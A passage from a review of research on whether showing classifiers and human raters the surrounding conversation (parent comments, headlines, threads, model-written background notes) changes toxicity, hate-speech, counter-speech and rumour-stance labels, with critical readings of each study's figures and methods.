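### Predicting which comments need their parent

Several of the same researchers then set out to find more context-sensitive comments. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 items from Civil Comments, whose original raters had seen each comment alone, and had five new raters judge each one with its parent in view. They gave every comment a sensitivity score:

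$$\delta = s_{\text{alone}} - s_{\text{context}}$$

Each s is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. A positive score means context made the comment look less toxic. "Oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" scored −43 points, because 37% of raters called it toxic alone and 80% did when they saw the comment it answered, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." Another commenter asked whether someone was revealing their "innate bigotry and racism". Seventy per cent of raters called that toxic alone, but none did after reading the parent comment, which accused immigrants of ruining their own country and coming to do the same again.

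The share of raters who said "toxic" fell for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. These figures overstate the effect of context. Xenos and colleagues report ten original raters per comment, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count only four for two thirds of Civil Comments. Shares from four raters are multiples of 25%, and shares from five are multiples of 20%. The two can match only if both panels are unanimous, so a single dissenter is enough to make a comment look context-sensitive.

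After the ratings were rounded to a yes-or-no label, 5.3% of the comments changed label, almost exactly the Wikipedia figure. But most of the changes in the share of raters calling a comment toxic were decreases, the opposite of the Wikipedia result. The paper mistakenly describes this as consistent with the 2020 results. The new raters were also different people, recruited years after the original ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of context with the effect of changing the raters.

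Xenos and colleagues then ran Perspective with and without the parent comment and compared its scores with the in-context ratings. Adding the parent made no visible difference across all 10,000 comments, but it clearly reduced Perspective's average error on comments whose sensitivity score was at least 20 points in either direction.

However, the added text may have reduced the error merely by diluting the comments. Most of these comments looked toxic alone and harmless in context. Joining almost any neutral text to a nasty-looking comment will probably lower its score, which would reduce the error even if the added text were irrelevant. Pairing each comment with a randomly chosen parent would test this. The researchers did try artificial parents, but they report only that the error still grew with sensitivity.

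The more useful part of the paper is a model that predicts the sensitivity score. A fine-tuned BERT that read only the target separated sensitive from insensitive comments with an AUC of 80.5%, against 71.7% for a simple linear model based on word counts. Simple ways of adding the parent didn't improve the prediction, which makes sense because a reader can tell that a bare "NO!!" needs its parent without seeing what the parent says.

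Such a model could save labelling effort. The researchers used it to pick the 250 comments most likely to be context-sensitive from a pool of about two million, and had people rate them with the parent comment. By a threshold that allowed for disagreement among raters, 99 of the 250 (39.6%) were context-sensitive, compared with 43 of 250 random comments (17.2%). Finding 99 by random sampling would have meant labelling about 575 comments. A platform could use the same model to decide when a moderator needs to open the thread. It would also make it easier to follow Ferreira and colleagues' advice to use context only for difficult messages.

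The predictor probably detects some kinds of context-sensitive comment more easily than others. Three of the paper's six examples mention gay people and looked toxic to most raters only when the parent comment was hidden. A model can learn that such words often cause false alarms. It would have more trouble with "Great argument!", because nothing in the wording suggests that the parent might make it mocking. A dataset built with this tool may therefore include plenty of harmless comments that look toxic alone, but too few whose toxicity is apparent only with the parent.

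### When swearing is friendly

People judged tweets much more leniently when they saw the context. Menini and colleagues had workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets in view. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets without context. Workers labelled 800 tweets (10%) as abusive with context and 1,472 (18%) without it.

Much of the difference came from swearing. In one exchange, a user plans to phone someone who has ignored an email and ask, with some swearing, whether they are handling it. A second user replies "I'm fucking hanging up now", which is a joke about how the call will go. The correlation between containing a swear word and receiving the abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

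Menini and colleagues also found that raters who saw the preceding tweets labelled 12% of tweets abusive when there was one preceding tweet, but only 6% when there were six or more. Part of this difference comes from the tweets themselves, because raters who saw no context also labelled fewer tweets abusive in the longer threads (14%, against 20% for tweets with one preceding tweet). The effect of context still grew with its length. Seeing the preceding tweets reduced the share labelled abusive by 42% when there was one and by 56% when there were six or more.

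Missing data may also have exaggerated how much of the abuse was friendly banter. The tweets came from an older collection, and the researchers could still retrieve 55% of its harmless tweets but only 38% of its abusive ones. Users had deleted some of the others, and Twitter had suspended some accounts. If the worst abuse was the most likely to disappear, banter would make up an unusually high share of the abusive tweets that remained. Still, it's plausible that context works differently on Twitter and Wikipedia. Wikipedia editors swear less at their friends, so reading the thread corrects fewer false alarms and reveals more veiled insults.

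Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined why the Twitter labels changed. One of them reread all 1,070 tweets whose label differed between the two rounds, of which 871 had lost the abusive label and 199 had gained it. That reader attributed 55% of the changes to context, 21% to mistakes by the raters without context, and 10% to mistakes by the raters with context, and judged the remaining 14% too unclear for either label to be wrong.

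This is the opinion of one person, who knew both labels. But it is the only estimate among these early experiments of how many label changes were noise, and it is high. It leaves about 590 tweets, or 7% of the set, that needed their context. If the same proportion applied to the Wikipedia experiment, about seven of the 13 comments whose labels changed would have needed theirs.

When context made a tweet look non-toxic, it usually did so by showing that the topic was ordinary. For instance, one user swore while cheering on mongooses that attack snakes, in reply to news of a man found inside a python. When context made a tweet look toxic, the conversation around it was often already hostile. Sarcasm explained about 13% of the toxic tweets in a sample that the reader examined more closely.

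### Why the scores fell

Anuchitanukul and colleagues did this rereading to prepare for a test of classifiers. After correcting or removing some of the labels, they scored a BERT that saw each tweet alone against labels assigned in context, a comparison that Menini and colleagues had left out. It reached an F1 of 0.403 on the toxic class. A BERT that also received the earlier tweets, as Menini's had, reached 0.390.

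The extra text lowered the score by about 0.013, so most of the fall that Menini and colleagues observed when they gave context to both BERT and the annotators probably came from the labels. This makes sense because, when people judge tweets alone, their labels follow profanity closely enough that a classifier can do well by spotting it. That shortcut mostly stops working once the annotators know who is joking. The F1 of 0.403 is lower than one would expect on ordinary tweets because about 40% of the test tweets had labels that had changed.

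The researchers also designed three classifiers that encode the context separately from the target, and tested them on six datasets. The table compares a BERT given only the target, a BERT given the target and its context as one text, and the best of the three new designs.

| Dataset | Isolated | Joined text | Best new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menini's tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Conversations written to fool a classifier | 0.661 | 0.614 | 0.662 |
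| People provoking a chatbot | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.765 |
| Reddit threads found by hate keywords | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.811 |
| Gab threads found by hate keywords | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.911 |
| Reddit, Contextual Abuse Dataset | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |

Joining the texts was worse than leaving the context out on every dataset, partly because long inputs ran past BERT's limit. Separate encoding always did at least as well as the isolated BERT, but the gains were small. They are also slightly flattering, since a different design won on different datasets and the table takes the winner each time. (The paper's text gives a gain of 0.14 on the tweets, but its own results show 0.01.)

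The clearest gain was on abusive Reddit comments that annotators had marked as needing context, where F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.681. Every comment in this subset is abusive, so false alarms are impossible and the rise means that the classifier found about 52% of the comments instead of 39%. The same design also did better on the full Reddit dataset, so the gain didn't come merely from labelling more comments as abusive.

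On the tweets whose label had changed, the best new design scored 0.220, lower than the 0.28 it would have scored by flagging all of them. The classifiers still reacted to the swear words even when their input included the conversation.

Training on invented examples showed how hard it is to fix this without making other results worse. The researchers had a language model write tweets and contexts in which profanity was harmless or polite words were toxic. A classifier trained only on these scored 0.449 on the changed tweets, but its score on the full test set fell from 0.413 to 0.237 because it had learned to reverse the obvious answer, which is usually right.

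### What later work found

A toxic-or-not label can hide how badly people misread a reply when they can't see the comment it answers (its parent). *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) added a third category, counter-hate, for comments that challenge someone else's hate. Of the replies that raters labelled counter-hate with the parent in view, only 26% received that label without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. A moderation system trained on labels made without context would therefore learn to label some objections to hate speech as hate.

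The direction of the change also depends on whom a comment is about. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one comment before and one after each of 2,520 posts about minority groups and women. Half of these pairs were meant to be harmful and half benign. With context, labels for posts about Muslims, Black people and women changed more often from harmless to toxic, while labels for posts about the other five groups changed more often from toxic to harmless. The posts were also machine-written, so these patterns may partly reflect how language models write such conversations.

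Every model that Suvarna and colleagues tested on the posts with context was less accurate on them than on the whole test set. GPT-4o, for example, scored 64.2% on the posts with context and 67.9% overall. The posts and labels also differed, so the gap doesn't show that context made the models less accurate. Testing that would require running the models on the same posts and labels with the context removed from the input, and that comparison is missing.

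Recent datasets often assume that context is needed. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed native speakers of six languages whole chains of Reddit comments, and collected no labels without them. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what toxicity is. If so, people who label a comment on its own are answering a different question from people who see the discussion. That seems right for "Great argument!" and less important for a plain slur. Models that are given the context may still not use it as people do. Yue and Vance found that toxic comments appear to draw toxic replies more strongly when raters see the parent comment, whereas labels from language models show a weaker link.

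Some studies do report that classifiers gain from context. Brook and Markov list three earlier studies with gains of 2 to 6 points of F1. Between them, these studies added article titles, usernames and previous comments. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, report substantial improvements from adding features of the parent tweet, but their labels came from Perspective, and people checked some of them. Perspective scores each text on its own, so the results mostly show that information about the parent helps a classifier predict Perspective's labels.

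*Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) reports a better test on the Contextual Abuse Dataset, whose annotators had read the full preceding thread. They labelled one comment that reads only "No u" as abusive because it belongs to a chain of retorts that began with a homophobic insult three steps earlier. A classifier that saw only the parent comment would miss that insult.

Their classifier represents the thread as a graph that links each comment to the one it answers. The graph includes the original post, the path of replies down to the target, and a few of the most popular other comments, which is roughly what a Reddit user would see before replying. BERT produces an embedding of each comment. The graph network then updates each embedding using those of the comment's neighbours, and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. After three rounds of updates, the target's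 embedding can include information from comments three links away.

The graph model reached an F1 of 0.762, averaged over ten training runs, compared with 0.745 for BERT given only the target comment. Feeding the same context to a model as one long text gave 0.742. The graph model's gain over BERT is small but probably real, since their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Two rounds of updating did about as well as three.

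Nouri and colleagues scored context-sensitive comments separately, as few others have done. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.1% on comments that annotators had marked as needing context, and from 81.7% to 84.2% on the others. The second group gained almost as much as the first, although context should hardly matter for it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger network or from a greater tendency to label comments abusive. Testing a graph model with the wrong thread would show how much.

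## Replies labelled for hate, constructive speech and agreement

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, adding the parent message raised a classifier's F1 on agreement by at most 2 points. This gain is small given that agreement is a relation between a reply and its parent, which should make the parent much more useful for labelling agreement than for labelling toxicity.

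Ida Dencker, Simon Karg and Kenneth Enevoldsen wanted to follow how hate and the responses to it develop in comment sections. They collected 7,388 comment-reply pairs, 6,199 in English and 1,189 in Danish. Most come from Twitter and concern politics. Another 1,000 come from Reddit and Gab, a far-right platform with little moderation.

Coders read both texts and gave each reply three labels. A reply is hateful if it expresses a wish to degrade, harass or intimidate people over political differences or out of prejudice. It is constructive if it objects to hostility, or defends or comforts the people under attack. A reply can be both. The third label records whether the reply agrees with its parent, disagrees with it or is unclear. Coders went by the writer's intent, so sarcastic agreement counts as disagreement.

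The researchers fine-tuned four multilingual encoders, fairly small models of the same kind as BERT. They trained each one once on the reply alone and once on both texts, with a separator token between them. The average pair has 84 tokens and the limit was 512, so few of the texts can have been cut short.

| Model (without → with parent) | Average F1 | Agreement | Hateful replies | Constructive replies |
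|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.813 → 0.816 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.816 → 0.820 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.806 → 0.786 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.790 → 0.793 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.37 | 0.74 → 0.73 |

The average covers all three labels and gives common answers more weight than rare ones. The last two columns show F1 on only the replies that are hateful or constructive. Including the parent message lowered this score for three of the four models.

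mmBERT's score on hateful replies fell from 0.55 to 0.37, the worst result. Its average still rose slightly, because only 15% of replies are hateful and the model improved a little on the other two labels. The researchers also kept whichever version of each model had the highest average accuracy, a rule that barely penalises missed hateful replies.

Swearing in the parent may have caused some of these problems. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, a study of Reddit by Xinchen Yu, Eduardo Blanco and Lingzi Hong, found more swearing in hateful replies than in replies that opposed hate, but the parents of the opposing replies tended to contain more swearing. The same swear word is therefore evidence for opposite labels depending on which side of the separator it is on, and a model that does not distinguish the two sides will make mistakes.

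### How a reply gives away its agreement

A program that always answered "disagree" would score about 0.21 on agreement. The models that saw only the reply scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the reply alone contained most of what they could learn about agreement.

Dencker and colleagues don't examine which words in a reply indicate its label, but some are easy to guess. People who object to a comment often open with "no", address its author as "you" or insult them. One reply in the data begins "You are not" and ends "You are simply an idiot." A reader can tell that it contradicts somebody without knowing what they wrote. Agreement may be harder to spot, since people often agree by adding a point of their own. Without the parent, all four models did better on replies that disagreed (0.76 to 0.80) than on replies that agreed (0.65 to 0.72). Among the agreement labels, the largest gain from adding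 the parent was also on agreeing replies, where multilingual-e5-large rose from 0.70 to 0.74.

The Reddit study provides some evidence that a reply's wording carries this information. Yu and colleagues first trained a model on a separate set of comments labelled as agreeing with, attacking or neutral towards another comment. They then trained it to find hate and counter-hate in the Reddit replies without showing it the parent comments. The first round of training raised F1 on counter-hate from 0.38 to 0.45. Question marks were also more common in counter-hate than in hate, often because the writer was asking a rhetorical question.

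The choice of data may also have made agreement easier to predict. An earlier project had selected the Reddit and Gab replies, about 14% of the data, as well-meaning answers to hate speech. A model that recognises that style can predict "disagree" without seeing the hateful comment. Dencker and colleagues also dropped English tweets on which three coders gave three different answers, which removed some of the replies whose wording offered the fewest clues.

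They also ran Jev, a commercial classifier that follows written instructions and had no training on their labels. Given both the reply and its parent, Jev scored 0.753 on agreeing replies and 0.782 on disagreeing ones, compared with 0.74 and 0.81 for the best fine-tuned model given the parent. Jev therefore did about as well on these two answers as a model trained on thousands of examples from the dataset, though the comparison is loose because Jev labelled the whole dataset and the fine-tuned models were scored on a fifth of it. They did not run Jev without the parent, which would have shown whether it was comparing the two texts or relying on the same cues in the reply.

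### How reliable the differences are

The coders often disagreed with one another. Dencker and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of coders, even if some of them skipped items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the disagreement among the coders, and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the English tweets, alpha was between 0.45 and 0.50 on the three labels. For the Danish tweets, it was 0.36 on constructive speech, 0.55 on agreement and 0.58 on hate. Yu and colleagues used 0.6 as their minimum and kept the less reliable labels out of their test set.

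A majority vote removes some of these errors, though not for the Reddit and Gab replies, which had one coder each. Unreliable labels can hide a real benefit of showing a model the parent, because if the parent helps the model find the right answer but the gold label is wrong, the answer is marked wrong.

The scores are also probably too high. Dencker and colleagues split the data once, into 80% for training and 20% for validation. They used the 20% to tune the settings, decide when to stop training and compute their reported scores. Without a separate test set, a model that happened to suit those replies would score higher than it would on new ones.

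The 20% comes to about 1,480 replies. A gain of 0.3 points corresponds to roughly four replies per label, and the paper gives no error bars. When Yu and colleagues retrained their own models from different random starting points, F1 typically varied by about a point, so the gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points in the average are indistinguishable from zero. The changes of 2 points in agreement might be real, but one run isn't enough to tell. There were about 226 hateful replies, so the fall in mmBERT's score on them is too large to be explained by a few unlucky examples, but that training run may have gone badly.

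### Counter-hate on Reddit

Yu and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison and concluded that context does help. They searched Reddit for comments containing words from two lists of hateful terms, then paired these comments with their parents and replies, which gave 6,846 pairs. People who had read the parent labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate or neutral.

A second panel labelled the replies alone, and 38.3% of the labels differed from the first panel's. By comparison, when Menini and colleagues had people label tweets twice, 13% of the tweets changed label. The reply "A brick is more effective" looked neutral alone, but it answers a comment suggesting that somebody should hit a woman in the face with a chair.

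The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reply alone and on the reply and its parent together, with a separator between them. Including the parent raised average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. The gain was largest for counter-hate, from 0.38 to 0.44, while hate rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and neutral replies from 0.69 to 0.70. Adding the discussion's title didn't help.

They also trained both versions on the less reliable labels and the separate agreement data. With this training, including the parent raised average F1 over several runs from 0.60 to 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This average is better evidence than any single run, but the paper's significance tests are less convincing than they look. Each test compares a context-aware model with the simplest isolated model. The simplest context-aware model doesn't differ significantly from that baseline, and the context-aware models that do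 had additional training as well as the parent.

The choice of pairs and labels probably explains why the parent helped here. Each pair contains a comment with a hateful term, so the parent is often hateful. To recognise counter-hate, a model has to know that the reply opposes something hateful, and part of that information is in the parent. In the Danish and English data, the hostility or goodwill of the political replies is usually clear without the parent.

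The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues found a 3-point gain on labels that often depend on the parent, and Dencker and colleagues found gains of 1 to 2 points on agreement in three of their four models.

Yu and colleagues also examined the errors that adding the parent comment corrected. In 48% of them, the reply alone contained too little information. Another 27% involved negation, as in "I don't see sexism as a joke", which the model without context had labelled neutral. But negation was also the most common problem in the errors their best context-aware model made, at 28%, followed by rhetorical questions at 27%. The parent comment supplies missing facts more reliably than it helps a model interpret difficult sentences.

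### Features of the person addressed

Alharthi and colleagues report larger gains from information about the parent tweet's author, the person a reply addresses. They added three groups of features to the text. The first is mostly counts, such as the number of characters or hateful words. The second includes the number of retweets and the sentiment of the reply. The third describes the account of the parent tweet's author, for example by its number of followers.

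BERT scored 0.70 on the reply's text alone and 0.82 with the parent's text and the first two groups. But the parent's text did not produce this gain. When the researchers added that text without any other features, BERT stayed at 0.70 and the three simpler classifiers got worse, falling from 0.74 to 0.65, from 0.75 to 0.69 and from 0.84 to 0.73. (The paper's list of features says that this condition used both texts, although its formal definition mentions only the parent's.)

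Many of the helpful features describe the reply itself. In one classifier, the most important count was the reply's length in characters, and the most important feature in the second group was its negative sentiment. An isolated classifier could use both, so a fair test would have given it these features before adding anything about the parent.

The labels also give such features an advantage, because Perspective's score for a reply ought to be easy to predict from how negative the reply sounds. The account features, which carry the most information about who is being addressed, added almost nothing, and gave F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.34 when used alone.

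### Headlines and earlier comments

When people discuss a news story, the headline is often more useful context than the previous comment. The best evidence comes from *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022). They collected 56,869 replies to tweets from Argentine news outlets, and annotators read each reply with the tweet and the article. All the replies were directly to the outlet, so the context never included another reader's comment.

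The researchers trained a Spanish version of BERT on the reply alone, on the reply with the outlet's tweet, and on the reply with both the tweet and the full article. F1 on hateful replies was 65.5 without context, 69.7 with the tweet and 68.1 with the tweet and article. These are averages of ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or less. The test replies belonged to 248 articles not used in training, so the model couldn't have memorised which headlines attract hate.

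Context helped more with some kinds of hate than others. F1 rose from 52.9 to 69.9 for hatred of criminals and from 36.6 to 48.2 for hatred of LGBTI people. For attacks on appearance, it rose only from 74.2 to 76.6, presumably because those replies contain the insult. By contrast, "this is great, an example to others" seems hateful only when the reader knows that it answers a report of neighbours beating an alleged car thief to death.

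This model was also trained on far more examples with context than the encoders in the Danish and English experiment. Pérez and colleagues first continued its general language training on about five million unlabelled comments, using the same combination of tweet and reply that it would later classify, and then fine-tuned it on 36,420 replies. Dencker and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 5,900.

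Some of the gain may still come from the topic. Stories about violent crime attract hatred of criminals, so a classifier can improve by giving every reply to such stories a higher hate score, regardless of what the reply means. Swapping in a different headline on the same topic would show how much of the gain depends on the actual story.

The same shortcut is a much bigger concern in Gao and Huang's earlier paper, *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017). They labelled 1,528 comments on ten Fox News articles. Adding both the headline and the commenter's username raised a simple classifier's F1 from 0.517 to 0.542. Adding the headline alone raised a neural network's F1 from 0.499 to 0.548.

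Some of these comments clearly have to be read with the headline. "Merkel would never say NO" becomes a vicious insult under a story about a German rape law. But with ten articles, the headline also identifies the thread. Gao and Huang used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is the test set once. If comments from one thread were in both the training and test data, the classifier could have learned which threads contained the most hate.

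*The Role of Context in Detecting the Target of Hate Speech* (Markov and Daelemans, 2022) reports the largest of the earlier gains, 6 points. Including the comment just before the one being labelled produced no gain in that experiment, though later work sometimes attributes the 6 points to previous comments.

One study used 3,346 hateful Dutch Facebook comments on news posts about migration. The task was to decide whether the hate was aimed at migrants or at somebody else. For example, the comment "I would have served pork steaks" is aimed at migrants if the story is about a Muslim woman who complained that a show had served her alcohol. A Dutch version of BERT scored 0.63 on the comment alone, 0.65 with the news post and 0.63 with the preceding comment. It scored 0.69 with the text that annotators had picked out as the relevant context.

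Markov and Daelemans call this an upper bound, since a working system wouldn't have annotators to pick the context. A more serious problem may be that the presence of context is itself a clue to the label. Annotators picked out context only for comments that needed it, so the other comments presumably had none attached. In the test set, 58% of the comments aimed at migrants needed context, against 38% of the others. Labelling a comment "migrants" whenever it had context attached, without using any of the text, would score about 0.59, close to the 0.60 the model scored when it received only the context.

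The detailed results fit this explanation closely. Among comments with a context, the model got better at recognising those aimed at migrants (from 67% to 81%) and worse at recognising the others (from 48% to 42%). Among comments without a context, it got worse on those aimed at migrants (from 71% to 65%) and better on the others (from 72% to 84%). A model that had learned to associate an attached text with migrants would produce this pattern. Attaching a random passage to the comments without a context would remove the clue.

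In the annotations, 1,394 comments needed context. Of these, 88% needed the news post, 7% the preceding comment and 5% a comment further up. Bourgeade, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise suggest in *Humans Need Context, What About Machines?* that the opening post may be more relevant than the parent comment. Which context matters most probably depends on the platform, because readers on a news page mostly react to the news, while people in a long Reddit argument react to one another.

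### Background written by a language model

When a post has no headline or parent post to add, background knowledge can be added instead. Brook and Markov gave the full text of each tweet to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and asked for a short factual paragraph explaining obscure names, relevant world knowledge and any implied meaning or sarcasm. They wanted background rather than a verdict, so the prompt didn't mention hate speech.

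The researchers tried two other ways of merging the texts, besides appending the note to the tweet or encoding it separately. Separate encoding still worked best, raising F1 on hateful tweets from 0.65 with the tweet alone to 0.69. One of the other methods, adapted from Bourgeade and colleagues, compresses the note into a single list of numbers and inserts it at the start of the tweet as if it were an extra word. It scored 0.64. In the other, Gemini rewrote the tweet to include the background, which scored 0.63. Both did worse than the tweet alone, so whether the background helped or hurt depended on how the researchers merged it.

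Gemini's notes were more relevant than the Wikipedia extracts the researchers also tested. For a tweet about Donald Trump seeking visas for foreign workers, the automatic Wikipedia search returned a definition of trump cards, while Gemini described his companies' use of a visa programme for temporary workers. But the notes had only a small advantage over ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Adding numerical representations of the ConceptNet entries that matched words in the tweet gave a macro F1 of 0.74, which was 0.01 below the best result with Gemini's notes.

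The notes may also pass on Gemini's judgement of whether a tweet is hateful. For example, the note for a tweet that called for killing all Christians included the statement that many definitions treat such calls as hate speech. When the researchers asked Gemini directly whether each tweet was hateful, it scored 0.70, below the 0.72 of the classifier given only the tweet. On a second dataset, of misogynous memes, Gemini's own answers scored 0.86, and its notes raised the classifier's score from 0.79 to 0.85. The notes thus helped more on the dataset where Gemini itself scored higher, as one would expect if they carried some of its judgement. Giving the classifier Gemini's yes-or-no answer instead of the note would show how much the background facts add.

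The best context-aware classifier also missed 158 hateful tweets that the isolated classifier had caught, and flagged 187 harmless ones that the isolated classifier had not. One of the harmless tweets warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The note described the movement's ideology, and the classifier labelled the warning as hate. The 158 missed tweets included the one about killing Christians, even though the note strongly implied that it was hateful.

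## The stance of replies in rumour threads

In research on rumours, a reply's label describes its relation to the claim that started the thread, which may be several messages earlier. This is harder than labelling agreement with a parent comment, because a reply can support a rumour by disagreeing with its parent. In the constructed example below, somebody posts a photo after a shooting and a later reply reads "That's not him."

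| Claim that starts the thread | What the reply answers | Stance of "That's not him" |
|---|---|---|
| This is a photo of the gunman | The claim itself | Denies the rumour |
| Police have released a photo of the wrong man | The claim itself | Supports the rumour |
| This is a photo of the gunman | "No, that's just my neighbour Tom" | Supports the rumour |

To label the reply in the third row, a classifier needs both the parent comment and the original claim. Some annotators might label that reply "comment", since ruling out Tom doesn't prove that the photo shows the gunman.

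### How people labelled the rumours

The best-known data come from PHEME, a research project on whether online rumours are true. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project labelled the data for a competition called RumourEval. Journalists looked through heavily retweeted posts about eight news events, such as the Charlie Hebdo shooting, and picked out those that reported unverified information. The researchers collected the replies, and crowd workers labelled each tweet as supporting the rumour, denying it, asking for evidence (a "query") or commenting without helping to settle whether it was true.

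The resulting 297 threads contain 4,519 tweets, of which 2,907 are comments and 344 are denials. The annotators agreed on 81.1% of the tweets that opened a thread but on 62.2% of the replies. Overall agreement was 63.7%, but chance alone would produce about 47% if each annotator used the four labels in roughly the final proportions, so Cohen's kappa would be around 0.32.

*SCRum-9* (2025), a more recent multilingual dataset of rumours, records this uncertainty more openly. Its annotators rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and must give a second-choice label if the rating is 3 or lower.

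### Following the branches of a thread

*Discourse-Aware Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media Using Sequential Classifiers* (Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues, 2017) uses the PHEME tweets to compare classifiers that label each tweet in isolation with sequential classifiers, which also take into account the tweets before it. These methods predate today's language models, but they make it unusually easy to identify the source of a gain from context.

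Their most successful sequential classifier was a branch LSTM, a neural network that keeps a running memory of earlier inputs. The method first splits the reply tree into branches, each running from the opening tweet to a reply that nobody answered. It represents each tweet by the average of its words' embeddings and a few features such as length and question marks. The network processes each branch from the top. At each tweet, it updates its memory and gives a probability for each of the four labels, using the current tweet and earlier ones but not later replies. A tweet that belongs to several branches counts only once in training.

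The researchers trained on seven events and tested on the eighth, repeating this until each event had been the test set. The branch LSTM reached a macro F1 of 0.449. A logistic regression, which classifies each tweet separately, scored 0.415 with the same features. Its score rose to match the LSTM's 0.449 when the researchers added information about the thread, including how closely the tweet resembled earlier ones and how long after the opening tweet it appeared.

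The table shows recall for each label.

| Label | Tweets | Logistic regression with thread features | Branch LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 910 | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| Deny | 344 | 13.0% | 21.2% |
| Query | 358 | 36.6% | 43.2% |
| Comment | 2,907 | 72.6% | 72.3% |

The branch LSTM correctly labelled about 73 of the 344 denials and mislabelled slightly more, about 77, as support. Only about one in five of the tweets it labelled as denials really were denials. Denials are hard to identify partly because negating words are common in them but also appear in the other kinds of tweet.

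(Combining these results with the label counts gives a macro F1 of about 0.52 for the LSTM and 0.49 for the logistic regression, although Zubiaga and colleagues report 0.449 for both. They don't explain the difference.)

The LSTM's 3.4-point lead over the isolated logistic regression does not cleanly measure what the thread contributes, because the two are different kinds of model and the comparison does not include an LSTM that reads only one tweet. The researchers also tuned the LSTM on one of the eight test events. The lead was 3.4 points with the features that worked best for the LSTM, but 1.5 points with all the features of the tweet itself.

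A branch LSTM won the RumourEval competition with 78.4% accuracy, but a system that labelled each tweet alone reached 78.0%, a difference of about four tweets. Labelling every tweet a comment would have scored 74.1%.

### Learning which labels follow which

A classifier can gain from a thread in two ways. It can use the earlier messages to work out what a reply such as "That's not him" means, as a reader would. It can also learn that certain labels tend to appear in certain places in a thread, which doesn't require understanding the reply.

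In the rumour data, the opening tweet nearly always supports the rumour, because it is the tweet that reports it. If all 297 opening tweets do, a rule that labels them "support" and everything else "comment" would score a macro F1 of about 0.33 without using the text. Zubiaga and colleagues tested something very close to this rule when they gave logistic regression only three facts about each tweet: whether it opened the thread, whether its author had opened the thread, and whether anyone had replied to it. The model scored 0.318.

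A classifier that labels each tweet alone has to infer from the wording whether the tweet opened the thread. A branch LSTM has this information in the order of its input, since the opening tweet is always first in a branch.

Labels may also depend on the labels just before them. One denial might attract others, for example, or a query might attract an answer. A linear conditional random field, or linear CRF, is designed to learn such patterns. For a branch of n tweets, it chooses the sequence of labels with the highest total score:

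$$\text{score}(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i, x_i) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} t(y_{i-1}, y_i)$$

The first term measures how well label y_i fits the text of tweet x_i. The second measures how often one label follows another. Without the second term, the model is essentially the isolated logistic regression. The parent tweet's text affects the reply's label only through the parent's own label, so the linear CRF can't learn that "That's not him" means different things under different claims.

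The linear CRF gained nothing over logistic regression. It scored 0.413 against 0.415, and it was behind with seven of the ten feature sets tested. A CRF that covers the whole tree instead of one branch scored 0.433. So the order of labels along a branch probably contributed little here, though patterns across the whole conversation may have added a point or two. The rest of the LSTM's lead could come from the words of the earlier tweets, from knowing which tweet came first, or from the LSTM being a more flexible model.

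### Language models on multi-turn threads

A prompted language model hasn't trained on the dataset's labels, so it has less opportunity to exploit their order. If seeing the thread improves its answers, a more plausible explanation is that the thread helps it understand the replies.

Xiang, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Not All or None* (2026), using 2,371 Reddit messages. The models classified the last message in a thread as for a topic, such as Tesla or Joe Biden, against it, or taking no side. This task differs from rumour stance because the topic is given in advance and the opening message may not make a claim about it. Each model received either the last message alone or the whole conversation up to and including it.

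| Model | Macro F1, last message only | Macro F1, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 53.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.3 | 50.3 |

When given the whole conversation, three models improved and two got worse. Splitting the results by topic and adding a Chinese dataset gives 29 comparisons, and F1 fell in 12 of them. These are small models by current standards. GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat stronger one, improved on three of the five English topics and on the Chinese data, where its F1 rose from 38.9 to 42.7.

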